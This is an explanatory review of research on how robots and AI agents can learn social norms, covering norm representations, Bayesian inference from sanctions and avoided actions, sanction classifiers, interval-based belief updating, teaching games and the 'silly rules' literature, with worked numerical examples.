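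This suggests that a robot should store a short list of prescriptions with each setting, where it can find them quickly, and store widely applicable norms only once. Malle, Bello and Scheutz propose a network in which each node is an instruction and each link represents how likely two norms are to become active together. They hypothesise that the norms for particular settings form tight clusters, with short paths between the clusters. The data also show that people recognise far more norms than they think of in a minute, so designers who collect norms by asking people to list them should also show them candidate norms and ask which ones apply.

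Two gaps remain between these studies and the format ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩. P is supposed to measure how many people obey a norm, but the studies measured how many named or recognised it. People also largely agree on the order of words such as "discouraged" and "forbidden", but the order doesn't show how far apart the words are, so a robot can't use it to determine whether talking in the library should be rated −0.7 or −0.5. That difference could matter when the robot has to choose between two breaches.

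Malle and colleagues do not expect any such collection to be complete. They call it a starting norm base and want the robot to improve it through feedback from people, first in a game and in virtual reality, and only later in the real world.

### Five capabilities for reading a group

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) begin with a machine that has no reliable list of norms for the group it is joining. They define normative competence as the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust. One of their examples is an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer and makes too many decisions for a person to supervise each one.

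The agent would first need to detect feedback and attribute it to the right action. A revoked certificate is easy to notice. It is harder to notice that a supplier has gradually stopped replying, and the agent may have done many things that could explain the silence.

The machine would also need to reason about actions it has not taken. Before raising prices during a shortage, it should predict how customers and regulators would classify the increase and whether they would punish it. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026) tests a related skill using made-up systems of rules, exceptions and priorities, where a solver can check what follows when a case is changed. The test is useful because a model can give the right verdict for the wrong reasons. However, working out what stated rules imply is easier to check, and probably easier to do, than predicting what customers will resent.

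The third capability is meta-learning, which means learning what sanctions have in common across groups. Someone who has lived in several countries knows that a sudden silence often follows a blunder, even when she cannot yet say what it was. The fourth is seeking information, which includes knowing whom to ask, since a court's ruling should count for more than a single angry post.

Finally, the agent should be able to tell its principal, the person or organisation it works for, how each choice is likely to affect the principal's standing in the community. For example, if a local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election, the agent should be able to tell the retailer how the community is likely to view complying or refusing. The agent should also distinguish between breaking a norm deliberately to contest it and breaking one by mistake.

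The essay also proposes a measure of competence, under which an agent is ε-competent if, across a range of groups, it scores within ε of an agent that already knew each group's rules. Suppose the informed agent scores 100 points, and every group has two rules that a newcomer can learn only by breaking them, losing 3 points each time. A newcomer that learns both rules this way scores at most 94, so its ε cannot be lower than 6. An agent could score well on this measure while breaking rules that nobody enforces, which is why Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell treat normative compliance as a separate property.

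Their list is a research agenda, and the first tests suggest that it describes real gaps in what language models can do. In 55.3 per cent of episodes, the best language model that Li and colleagues tested finished its task without breaking a hidden norm. Wynn and colleagues found that language models copied a group's meaningless habits along with the norm the group enforced.

### Noticing what matters

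Other researchers use "normative competence" to mean something else. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) uses it for abilities that go beyond superficial compliance. In *Alignment is normative competence in action*, from the MINT (Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory) Research Lab, it means reasoning well about what one ought to do. The lab looks for four properties of good reasoning: sensitivity, grounding, justification and coherence. It mostly avoids testing whether a model reaches the right verdict, since reasonable people disagree about verdicts.

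The morphine case illustrates these abilities. Sensitivity lets the robot notice that the patient is in pain, that he has already had a dose, and that the doctor is away. Grounding lets it treat those facts as reasons, with the pain counting for another dose and the earlier dose counting against it. Justification lets it get from those reasons to a decision. Coherence requires it to treat the next patient the same way unless something relevant is different.

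Judging a machine's reasoning avoids the need for an answer key, but even good reasons may have little to do with what the machine does. The lab acknowledges this, and suspects that models reason well about morality when asked but fail to notice moral features unprompted in unfamiliar situations. It also observes that showing incompetence is easier than proving competence. These are aims and hypotheses, and much of the research is still under way.

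### What each list leaves out

| Ability | Malle and Scheutz | Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell | MINT Research Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing norms by context and strength | Central | No particular format | Not included |
| Tracing sanctions to their causes | One kind of evidence among several | Central | Not included |
| Predicting how a group will respond | Implied | Central | Not included |
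| Asking when unsure | Included in the 2019 paper | Central | Not included |
| Explaining decisions | To anyone affected | Mainly to the principal | Central, as reasons |
| Noticing what matters when no norm applies | Hardly included | Not included | Central |

Malle and Scheutz focus on what a machine should store and how it should talk to people, and say little about whom it works for. If the manager of the care home tells the robot to switch off the television at nine and the residents have always watched until ten, the framework treats these as two norms to weigh but doesn't explain what the robot owes its employer.

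Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell deal with that relationship, and with groups whose rules the designers never saw. Their five capabilities would help little with a harm that draws no sanction. A resident with dementia might be distressed every time the robot comes in without knocking, but if neither she nor anyone else objects, the robot has no feedback to attribute.

A robot with the sensitivity the MINT lab describes might notice her distress and start knocking. But even if it reasoned flawlessly about comfort and fairness, it could still put a tray down on the empty armchair by the window, which everyone else knows to leave free for the woman who has lived there longest.

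## How can a machine infer a norm from behaviour and sanctions?

Suppose a care robot puts a tray on the empty armchair by the window and one of the residents tuts. The robot can tell that something was wrong, but not whether it was the armchair, the tray, the time of day or the noise it made on the way in. This is an example of the attribution problem, which is that a sanction shows that somebody disapproved but rarely shows what they disapproved of.

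The usual solution is to compare cases. A newcomer to an office building sees a man with a red bag come in through the left door, and the receptionist scolds him. The newcomer thinks three explanations are equally likely: the left door is forbidden, red bags are forbidden, or there is no rule and the receptionist made a mistake. In this example, people in the building sanction a breach with probability 0.6 and a permitted act with probability 0.02. To apply Bayes' rule, the newcomer multiplies the probability she gave each explanation by the probability of the scolding if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

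| What the newcomer sees | Left door forbidden | Red bags forbidden | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Red bag, left door, sanction | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Red bag, right door, no sanction | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| No bag, left door, sanction | 0.99 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The first sanction makes "no rule" very unlikely but fits the other two explanations equally well, so each now has a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.02) = 0.49. In the second case nobody objects, which would happen only 40 per cent of the time if red bags were forbidden and 98 per cent otherwise. The third case nearly settles the question because this visitor has no bag. If everyone who used the left door had also carried a red bag, the newcomer could have watched a thousand sanctions without learning which of the two was forbidden.

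She also learns more because the receptionist often speaks up. The participants in Quebec chose to speak directly to the offender only about 10 per cent of the time. With a sanction probability of 0.1 instead of 0.6, the same three observations would raise her belief in the door rule to 0.45, 0.47 and 0.82, and she would learn almost nothing from the silence in the second case.

She can also only choose among explanations she has thought of. If the real rule is that nobody may use the left door before noon, and she hasn't considered that rule, she will end up nearly certain of a false one.

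### Learning from what people avoid

A machine can infer some norms without seeing any sanctions. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that infer norms by noticing when others give up something they want. They tested the agents in a Markov game, a simulation where several agents act in steps, and each step changes a shared world and gives each agent a reward. The agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. Some agents are cleaners or farmers, and every agent has its own territory.

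In the main experiment, three experienced agents followed five norms, and a fourth had to work out what they were. The norms included a ban on entering another agent's land to get apples and a requirement that cleaners clean the river once it was more than 30 per cent dirty. The learner started with a list of 68 candidate norms. It assumed that all the other agents knew the same norms and followed them while otherwise pursuing their own interests.

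For each candidate norm, the learner predicts how an agent would plan if the norm were in force and compares that plan with what the agent does. It assumes that agents choose better actions exponentially more often, as researchers do when they infer preferences from choices. For example, if crossing a neighbour's land is worth 2 points more than going round it, an agent with no rule to follow would go round about 12 per cent of the time. If a rule made crossing worth 2 points less than going round, that would rise to about 88 per cent. Seeing the agent go round once therefore multiplies the odds that the rule is in force by about seven.

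A full calculation would have to consider all of the roughly 3 × 10²⁰ combinations of the 68 candidate norms. The learner instead updates its belief in each norm separately, as if that norm were the only one.

The learner became confident of most of the five real norms within 300 steps. By then it had found 83 per cent of them on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it believed in were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. The share that were real fell as it watched for longer, from 47 per cent a quarter of the way through to that 32 per cent.

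Some of the false norms were harmless, because they overlapped with real ones. An agent that has to clean the river at 30 per cent dirt will also look as if it has to clean at 40. Others came from coincidence. The learner inferred that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty. A care robot that learned this way might refuse to enter a room because nobody had needed to go in that week.

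The learner also missed a real norm. Farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples, but they often failed because they had to chase the cleaners around the map. After 300 steps, the learner's confidence in this norm averaged only 0.4. It couldn't distinguish a duty that is hard to fulfil from one that doesn't exist.

Duties were also fragile in another experiment, in which old agents died and were replaced by new ones that knew none of the norms. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the duties disappeared even when agents lived for 600. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from, and agents often abandoned a duty halfway through because they kept resampling which norms to follow.

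Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast their 300 steps with the millions that agents need when they learn norms by trial and error. The difference is less impressive given that their learner could see everything, had a reasonably accurate model of its world, and started with a list that contained all the correct norms. Trial-and-error learners usually begin with none of this. But a person starting a new job also knows a great deal about what people want and what sorts of rules offices have, so the head start is not unrealistic. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) reports that a model of this general kind, which separates what people want from what their norms require, predicted very well how people inferred norms in two scenarios.

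### Learning from everybody's sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues used sanctions as the main evidence of the norm. Their agents can "zap" one another at short range. The first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second one soon afterwards removes it from the game for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. Every agent receives a record of all the zaps, and of each time one agent could have zapped another but did not, which counts as approval.

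Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a neural network that estimates the probability that the group would sanction the agent in a given scene. Training adjusts the network to assign as high a probability as possible to the recorded zaps and non-zaps. The agent then receives a small bonus for zapping somebody when its classifier puts the probability at 0.5 or more and, in the main experiments, a penalty twice as large for zapping when the estimate is lower. This directly encourages the agent to punish as the group does, but not to obey the norm itself. It learns to obey because being zapped reduces its reward.

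Vinitsky and colleagues tried this in two games. In one, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Everyone would do best if the group planted a single colour, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. In the other game, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

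Groups with the classifier did better in both games, on average, than groups without it. In the berry game, the most common colour grew to more than half of all the berries. Agents zapped one another no less than before, and more in the pollution game, so the improvement must have come from agents zapping one another for different things. Some groups settled on a bad norm, planting blue berries, which nobody preferred, because a few agents happened to plant blue early and the group started to punish everyone else.

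It was unusually easy for these agents to tell what another agent had done. An agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned and turns grey when it eats, so the evidence is visible when another agent decides whether to zap it. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to meeting a child with chocolate on his face. The classifier receives only a single frame, so it could not learn a rule against breaking a promise, or any other rule whose violation leaves no visible evidence.

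The 0.5 threshold would be too high for human groups. If the participants in Quebec did nothing about 73 per cent of breaches, an accurate classifier would give a typical breach a 27 per cent chance of a sanction, so an agent with this design would be penalised for punishing it. A lower threshold would help, but somebody would have to choose it for each group.

All the agents in these games learned together, and their norms grew out of whatever they happened to punish at the start. The experiments show that agents of this kind can settle on shared rules and enforce them, but they do not show that one of them could join an established group and work out its rules.

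### Telling ignorance from disagreement

If a robot's belief that people are allowed to talk in the library is 0.5, the robot may have no evidence, or it may have asked a hundred visitors and found them evenly split. It should find out more in the first case, but more questions won't help in the second. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle distinguish these cases by giving each norm an interval instead of a single number. The lower end measures the evidence for the norm, and the upper end is 1 minus the evidence against it. A robot with no evidence starts with [0, 1].

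The evidence comes from sources, which could be visitors, a librarian or a sign on the wall. Each source supports a norm, rejects it or leaves it open, and a robot can give more weight to the more reliable ones. With each new piece of evidence, both ends of the interval move part of the way towards it:

new value = p₁ × old value + p₂ × value given the new evidence, where p₁ + p₂ = 1

Suppose p₂ is 0.2. If the first visitor thinks that talking is allowed, the interval goes from [0, 1] to [0.2, 1]. If the second thinks it isn't, the interval becomes [0.16, 0.8]. After twenty visitors who alternate between yes and no, the interval is about 0.01 wide and close to 0.5, as it should be when visitors are evenly divided. The method needs no prior probabilities, so nobody has to decide in advance how likely it is that a library bans talking.

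Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) tested the method in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* by giving the algorithm 30 people's answers about which actions were allowed in a library and on a jogging path. The algorithm's intervals narrowed towards the share of people who said an action was allowed, and it kept the norms for the two settings separate even for actions that appeared in both, such as running.

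The other paper has a more revealing test, in which two simulated agents moved from a library into a boardroom. The first always had the correct location, while the second was uncertain of its location near the doorway and counted observations made there towards both settings. In the survey data, 42 per cent of people thought talking was allowed in the library. The first agent's final interval for that proportion was [0.27, 0.64], which contains the correct figure. Uncertainty about location led the second agent to a more confident but wrong estimate, with a much narrower interval of [0.57, 0.78]. The second agent also arrived at [0.29, 0.89] for drinking in the library, although the only data on drinking came from the boardroom. The first agent correctly stayed at [0, 1].

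In both tests the algorithm learned from people's direct answers about what is allowed, which are clearer evidence than a robot would get by watching. Sarathy and colleagues propose treating behaviour as endorsement, so a visitor who sits quietly endorses a norm of being quiet. By the same logic, a man shouting into his phone endorses shouting. The robot would need to give his behaviour less weight, but to do so it would have to know already that he is behaving badly or notice people frowning at him.

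### Asking people to teach the robot

A teacher can remove the attribution problem by saying what was wrong. Malle and colleagues propose improving a robot's starting norm base through a Norm-Learning Game, in which a teacher gives the robot a setting and a task, such as delivering Ms Jones's medication to her room. The robot proposes a sequence of actions, and the teacher corrects it.

The design allows for three kinds of mistake, each with its own remedy:

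- The robot may have the wrong setting, perhaps because it treats an occupied room like an empty one. The teacher names the setting and points out what distinguishes it.
- It may lack a norm. The teacher adds one, for example that collecting pain medication requires the chief physician's permission.
- It may give a norm the wrong strength. If it walks straight in because the door is open, the teacher can explain that announcing itself matters more, and the robot adjusts the strengths while keeping both norms.

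Malle and colleagues think that prohibitions are hard to learn by observation, because people in a well-behaved community rarely break them. This seems to contradict the apple game, where agents learned prohibitions quickly and had more trouble with duties. But those agents knew what the others wanted, so they could treat a hungry agent's detour around an orchard as evidence of a rule. If a robot sees a nurse walk past a cupboard and doesn't know whether she needs anything from it, it can't tell whether she is obeying a rule.

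In the teaching game the robot can break rules safely, since it only proposes actions. It can also compare different teachers' corrections and ask about contradictions. Malle and colleagues limited teachers to fixed types of feedback so that the robot would need less language processing. Current language models would make this restriction largely unnecessary. But Malle and colleagues had not yet fully tested the method, so the case for it rests on its design. Teaching also takes people's time, and teachers can pass on only the norms they notice. For example, a nurse who couldn't say how much eye contact is proper with a senior doctor might still correct a robot for staring, but only if the game showed her the robot doing it.

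### Data, noise and change

| Method | What it needs | What misleads it | When a norm changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian rule induction | A few hundred steps of behaviour, a list of candidate norms, a model of what others want | Things nobody happens to do, and duties people often fail to fulfil | Old evidence slows it down |
| Classifier trained on sanctions | Very many sanctions that everyone can see | Sanctions for selfish reasons, and breaches people ignore | Stops updating partway through training |
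| Belief intervals | About 30 judgements per setting in the tests | Mistaking one setting for another | Recent evidence can count more |
| Direct teaching | A starting list and people's time | Teachers who disagree or forget | Somebody has to correct it |

Nobody seems to have run the four methods on the same task, so a comparison has to rely on how they work and on separate tests. The classifier requires the most training, at hundreds of millions of steps. When Vinitsky and colleagues let each agent learn only from the sanctions it had observed itself, the group did better than one without classifiers but worse than one with public sanctions. This difference matters because most sanctions among people are private or silent.

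The methods deal with noise in different ways. The newcomer at the office allowed for mistakes explicitly, with her figure of 0.02. This works well if the figure is about right, but if the receptionist scolds one innocent visitor in five, the newcomer will infer rules that don't exist. The classifier averages over many zaps, some of which agents fire only to get at a berry first. The interval method can discount unreliable sources but needs a separate estimate of their reliability.

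Changing norms are difficult for all of them. Suppose the office drops the rule about the left door just after the newcomer has become 99 per cent sure of it. Each time someone without a bag uses the door and nobody objects, the odds in favour of the rule fall by a factor of about 2.5, so her belief drops below one half after five such visits. Each further sanction she had seen while the rule was in force would add nearly four visits to that number. A learner with years of experience could keep obeying a rule long after it was dropped, unless the learner allowed for the possibility that rules change.

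The classifier has the opposite problem. When Vinitsky and colleagues kept training it throughout, the group's rewards rose sharply and then collapsed. They couldn't establish why, but one likely reason is that the classifier forgets a rule once everyone obeys it and nobody is punished for breaking it. They therefore froze the classifier partway through training, which preserves the old norms but prevents it from learning new ones.

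With a fixed p₂, the interval method gradually discounts old evidence, so it can follow a change. However, definite answers only narrow the interval, so while the norm is changing, the robot would move from the old value to the new one without appearing unsure.

### When only a breach reveals the rule

A machine that acts in the world, instead of only watching or listening, also has to decide how much to risk in order to learn. Hadfield and her co-authors model this problem as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses a series of actions in a world whose rules it doesn't fully know. They base their formal definition of normative competence on this model.

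The agent must infer the normative environment, θ = (C, σ, π*), where C is the group's classification of each action in each situation as permissible or not, σ describes how members respond to breaches, and π* is how everyone behaves in equilibrium. The agent has a belief over the possible environments and updates it after each response. Its reward combines the ordinary payoff of an action with the sanctions it can expect.

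One way to write the condition for ε-competence is

E[V(informed agent) − V(learner)] ≤ ε,

where V is total expected reward, the informed agent knows θ from the start, and the average runs over all the groups the agent might join.

When an agent can discover a rule only by breaking it, the lowest possible ε depends on the stakes and on how long the agent stays. For example, suppose the newcomer arrives at an empty building with a camera over the left door. She has nobody to watch or ask, and thinks the door is equally likely to be forbidden or allowed. Using the left door saves her 1 point a day. If it is forbidden, she has a 60 per cent chance of a 5-point fine each time, so she loses 2 points per use on average, after counting the point she saves. This example assumes that she is never fined by mistake.

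If only today mattered, she should stay away from the door, because she can expect to lose half a point by using it. But she will be there for ten days. If she never tries the door, she gives up 10 points when it is allowed and nothing when it is forbidden, an average loss of 5 compared with someone who knew the rule. If she uses it until she gets a fine and then stops, she loses nothing when it is allowed and about 3.3 points when it is forbidden, an average of about 1.7. No strategy does better, so no newcomer to this building can have an ε below about 1.7.

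Li and colleagues designed their test of language models to allow such experiments. A model can always carry out a forbidden action, and it then receives a public sanction. In most real groups, a newcomer can learn the norm with less risk by asking, reading a sign or waiting for someone else to try the action first. Hadfield and her co-authors expect that easily consulted institutions and the features common to human norm systems will keep the unavoidable loss small.

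The calculation also implies that the longer an agent expects to stay, the more worthwhile it is to break a suspected rule to see what happens. That does little harm if the worst outcome is a fine. But if the door is closed because residents with dementia might wander through it into the road, opening it to see who complains is a terrible way to learn. The model reflects that danger only if the sanction is equally serious.

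## Why might arbitrary rules help agents learn norms?

A newcomer who wants to know whether people in a building enforce their rules would do better to watch a rule whose breach harms nobody than an important one. Most groups have many such rules, about things like what colour to wear to a funeral, how to greet people or which hand to use for a task. Members scold or avoid anyone who breaks them, although the behaviour itself leaves nobody better or worse off. Hadfield and her co-authors call them "silly rules". Breaking an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly harms people's welfare or their cooperation.

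"Silly" describes only a rule's direct effects, and people may hold a silly rule sacred. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) takes its main example from ethnographers' work on the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four hours or more a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow, and keep finished arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

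A machine that learned to make arrows by working out what helps an arrow fly would leave out the warm smoke and dark feathers that the Awá's rules require. Such rules also pose a problem for social scientists, who usually explain a norm by its benefits, such as helping people share food or stay out of one another's way. A rule about feathers has no benefit of that kind.

### Seeing whether anyone enforces the rules

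Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think silly rules help members see whether their group still punishes rule-breaking. They call this legibility, a term from robotics for movement that makes a robot's intentions easy to read.

Suppose a firm has a serious rule against taking credit for a colleague's work, and only 1 in 50 dealings between employees tests it (the numbers here are invented). In her first 100 dealings, a new employee will have about two chances to see whether anyone enforces the rule. If the firm also has rules about dress, greetings and seating, so that 1 dealing in 5 tests some rule, she will see about 20 tests. She can learn about the serious rule from the extra tests only if the people who enforce the dress code would also object when someone takes credit for a colleague's work.

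In the model, members of a group repeatedly meet in random pairs. At each meeting, one member is the potential victim, the other is a bystander, and an outsider has the chance to break one of the group's rules. Some members are punishers, who always punish a breach when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. The outsider can tell which type the bystander is, and breaks the rule only if the bystander is not a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider keeps it and loses 1 when he breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim's score doesn't change either way.

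Three numbers describe the group:

- θ is the share of members who are punishers.
- d, the density, is the share of meetings in which a silly rule applies.
- c is what a punisher pays at each meeting to signal that she will punish.

Members know the rules and the payoffs but not θ. Each member keeps two numbers, α and β, that work like counts of the punishers and non-punishers she has met. After each meeting, she adds 1 to α if the bystander was a punisher and 1 to β otherwise. She estimates the chance that the next bystander is a punisher as α / (α + β). Before each meeting, she can leave the group for good and receive 0 from then on. Ignoring c, she should stay if more than half the members are punishers.

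Silly meetings come on top of the important ones and do not replace them. To keep the comparison fair, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make members more patient as the density rises. If γ is the weight that a member puts on the next meeting when there are no silly rules, the adjusted weight is

γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ).

For example, if γ is 0.99 and d is 0.9, the adjusted weight is 0.999, and the important meetings are worth exactly as much to her as before.

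If members lose nothing by signalling, silly rules only help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that as d approaches 1, a member's loss from not knowing θ at the start shrinks to zero. In the proof, she watches 1/√(1 − d) meetings and then decides permanently whether to stay. As d rises, she gets more evidence with less risk, because she watches more meetings but fewer important ones. When d is 0.99, she watches ten meetings, of which 0.1 are important on average. When d is 0.9999, she watches a hundred, of which 0.01 are important on average.

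### When silly rules cost something

Punishing usually has some downside, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated groups with c above zero, in three situations. Each group began with 100 members, and they ran 1,000 groups for each combination of c and density. They measured how many groups still had at least two members, and how large the groups were, over timesteps that averaged one important meeting each.

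| Situation | Share of punishers | Starting α : β | Effect of a high density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled group | 0.6 | 30 : 20 | More members leave and more groups collapse |
| Loss of confidence without cause | 0.6 | 1.2 : 0.8 | More groups survive, if c is low |
| Real loss of punishers | 0.4 | 1.2 : 0.8 | Groups collapse sooner, if c is low |

In the settled group, members already have a good idea of how many punishers there are, so they learn almost nothing from silly rules and are worse off for having them. When c was 0.02, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest stayed the same size throughout.

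In the second situation, enforcement is unchanged, but members are unsure of it. After meeting one non-punisher, a member of the settled group lowers her estimate of the share of punishers from 0.6 to 0.59, while an unsure member lowers hers to 0.4 and may leave a group worth staying in. Without silly rules, she must risk a loss at every meeting to learn more. With a silly-rule density of 0.9, nine meetings in ten carry no such risk. About 75 per cent of groups at this density survived 250 timesteps, with around 50 members on average. At lower densities, even the surviving groups lost most of their members.

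In the third situation, most members really have stopped punishing, and everyone would do better to leave. With c at 0.0005, groups with many silly rules mostly collapsed within a few timesteps, while the other groups took much longer to collapse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this faster collapse adaptability, and it saves the members from further losses.

The paper gives no exact cost at which the benefit disappears, but the payoffs imply a limit. With 60 per cent punishers, an important meeting is worth 0.2 to the victim on average, and so 0.1 to a member who is equally likely to be the victim or the bystander. A punisher incurs c/(1 − d) in signalling costs for every important meeting. This exceeds 0.1 when c is above 0.01 at a density of 0.9, or above 0.005 at a density of 0.95. Above these thresholds, punishers lose by being members however much they learn, so the benefit must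 disappear at some lower cost. Punishers also have the most reason to leave, because only they bear the signalling costs, and each departure makes the group less valuable to everyone who remains.

### Agents that have to learn how to punish

Agents in this model know from the start what counts as breaking a rule and how to punish it. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. Its agents are neural networks that begin by acting at random and learn by trial and error which actions earn points. They have no concept of a rule or a punishment, and they have to learn even how to walk up to another agent and aim at it.

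Eight agents at a time move around a small two-dimensional world and eat berries of 24 colours. Berries are plentiful, so the agents don't have to compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only 100 steps later, when it cuts the value of every further berry from 4 points to 1. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which ones caused the drop, which is a version of the attribution problem.

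Agents can also fire a punishing beam at one another. An agent that eats a taboo berry becomes "marked", which means the other agents see it change colour, though it can't see the change itself. The mark disappears once the agent is punished.

| Action | Agent that acts | Agent it hits | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat a berry | +4 | | +4 |
| Eat a berry while poisoned | +1 | | +1 |
| Punish a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
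| Punish an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions: one with no taboo, one where only the poisonous berry was taboo, and one where a harmless berry was taboo too, which added a silly rule to the important one. They trained 15 separate populations in each of the two conditions with a taboo.

The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when eating it was taboo, because a punishment of 35 points soon after eating it was much easier to connect with the berry than a weaker appetite 100 steps later. After the early learning, groups with this taboo earned more points than groups without one, even after subtracting the points lost through punishment.

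The silly rule raised the group's total reward further, but only for part of the training. Köster and colleagues split training into ten periods, and groups with the extra taboo earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correcting for the ten comparisons. The silly rule affected what the agents ate for longer. Late in training, groups with two taboo berries ate fewer taboo berries in total than groups with one.

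### Why practice with one rule helps with another

The agents soon stopped punishing unmarked agents, which only lost them points. Then they got better at punishing marked ones. They started to avoid the taboo berries only once punishment had become reliable, and after that there was less to punish.

A second taboo meant there were more marked agents to practise punishing early in training. Spotting, chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so practice gained on the harmless berry carried over to the poisonous one. Learning to comply doesn't carry over in this way, because an agent has to learn about each colour of berry separately. Köster and colleagues think this asymmetry explains the result. In their account, the silly rule trained the group to enforce, and better enforcement then taught each agent to avoid the poisonous berry.

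To check this, they took agents out of their groups at various points in training and put each one in a room with only a berry or one other agent. Learning was switched off, so the agents could only use what they had already learned. Agents that had trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish a marked agent and slower to approach the poisonous berry. This is better evidence than the group results, because in a group each agent's behaviour depends on what the others do.

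Among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more early on tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). Among populations that also had the silly rule, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant, possibly because all of these populations punished a lot early on and were seldom poisoned later, which left little variation to explain.

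### How far the results reach

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, had already varied the number of agents, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison took effect. The silly rule tended to help more when the poison was harder to identify, as it is with more colours or a longer delay. It also tended to help more in larger groups, though the benefit peaked at eight agents, the number in the standard version. None of these three relationships was steady. The benefit therefore seems real in this simulated world, but it depends on the settings.

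Wrongful punishment might have cancelled out the benefit of a second taboo. Hitting an innocent agent loses the group 55 points, as much as it loses when poisoned agents eat about 18 berries. Groups with two taboos punished more innocent agents at the start because they punished more overall. Later, some groups with one taboo went back to punishing at random, but no group with two did. Köster and colleagues could not explain this and note that such instability is common in this kind of training.

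A larger limitation is that the design makes transfer almost certain. A marked agent looks the same whichever taboo it broke, so the agents could hardly have learned to punish one breach without learning to punish the other. For people, violations look different, and learning to notice a bright feather doesn't teach someone to notice a colleague padding his expenses. Köster and colleagues also acknowledge that they built in the reward for punishing, which is 15 points for each correct punishment. They show that agents learn to punish faster when they have more opportunities to punish, but they don't claim to show why silly rules exist in human societies.

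The study did not compare the silly rule with a second useful rule. If the benefit comes from practice, a taboo on a second poisonous berry might have worked just as well. A silly rule could still have an advantage, because agents can break it while learning without poisoning anyone.

The earlier model makes a similar assumption about transfer, since its punishers enforce every rule and its other members enforce none. Some evidence supports this assumption. Researchers who compare cultures describe some as "tight", with strong norms and sanctions across many areas of life, and others as "loose". Participants in Désilets and colleagues' study also carried a way of punishing over to new breaches, though only slightly. But most people have met a manager who is strict about lateness and ignores bullying. A new employee who saw him punish latecomers would wrongly expect him to act on bullying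 too.

Another problem is that the benefit depends on silly rules imposing only a small burden, and hours of daily work on arrows that nobody fires seem like a large one. The model includes the burden of signaling on punishers, but not the burden of complying with the rules. It also treats rule-breakers as outsiders whose losses don't matter. The Awá man with the long arrows lives in the village, and if the others avoid him partly because of his feathers, he is harmed while everyone else gets the information.

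### Other explanations of arbitrary norms

Several other explanations could account for silly rules without any benefit to learning:

- **Group membership.** A distinctive haircut or greeting is a cheap way to show which group one belongs to, and members can then choose to cooperate with one another.
- **Caution about inherited practices.** People depend on customs whose purpose they don't understand, so they may keep all of them because they can't tell which ones matter.
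- **Discomfort with the unfamiliar.** Heyes argues that people feel better when they see familiar behaviour and worse when they see something unexpected, and are friendly or unfriendly accordingly. She offers this as an account of enforcement in general, but it would apply well to bright feathers.
- **Accident.** Wynn and colleagues point out that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule, so a chance beginning may be enough, as it was with the blue berries in Vinitsky and colleagues' game.

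Köster and colleagues accept that some of these explanations are probably correct, but doubt that together they are enough, because a society that kept silly rules only as badges or leftovers would do better with fewer of them. This objection is weak against the last two explanations, which don't require the rules to benefit a society.

The explanations make different predictions. If silly rules are badges, they should be easy to see and should differ most between neighbouring groups. If they help members see whether norms are enforced, they should be most common where members have reason to doubt one another, such as a port town full of strangers, and of little use in a village where everyone has known each other for decades. The model's defenders could reply that the village keeps them in case of a future crisis, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Both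 simulations show that silly rules can help a group under certain conditions, but neither shows that this is why people have them.

### Rules that look pointless to a machine

A machine should not discard silly rules, whether they began as badges or by accident. The people around it enforce these rules, and a care robot that ignores them will annoy the residents. Enforcement of silly rules is also evidence that people will enforce important ones. If the staff of a care home still correct one another about uniforms every day, the robot has some reason to think that they would also object to a skipped medication check, which it might see only once a year. This is weak evidence, because there are managers like the one who ignores bullying, and the robot should certainly not skip a medication check because the staff have become relaxed about uniforms.

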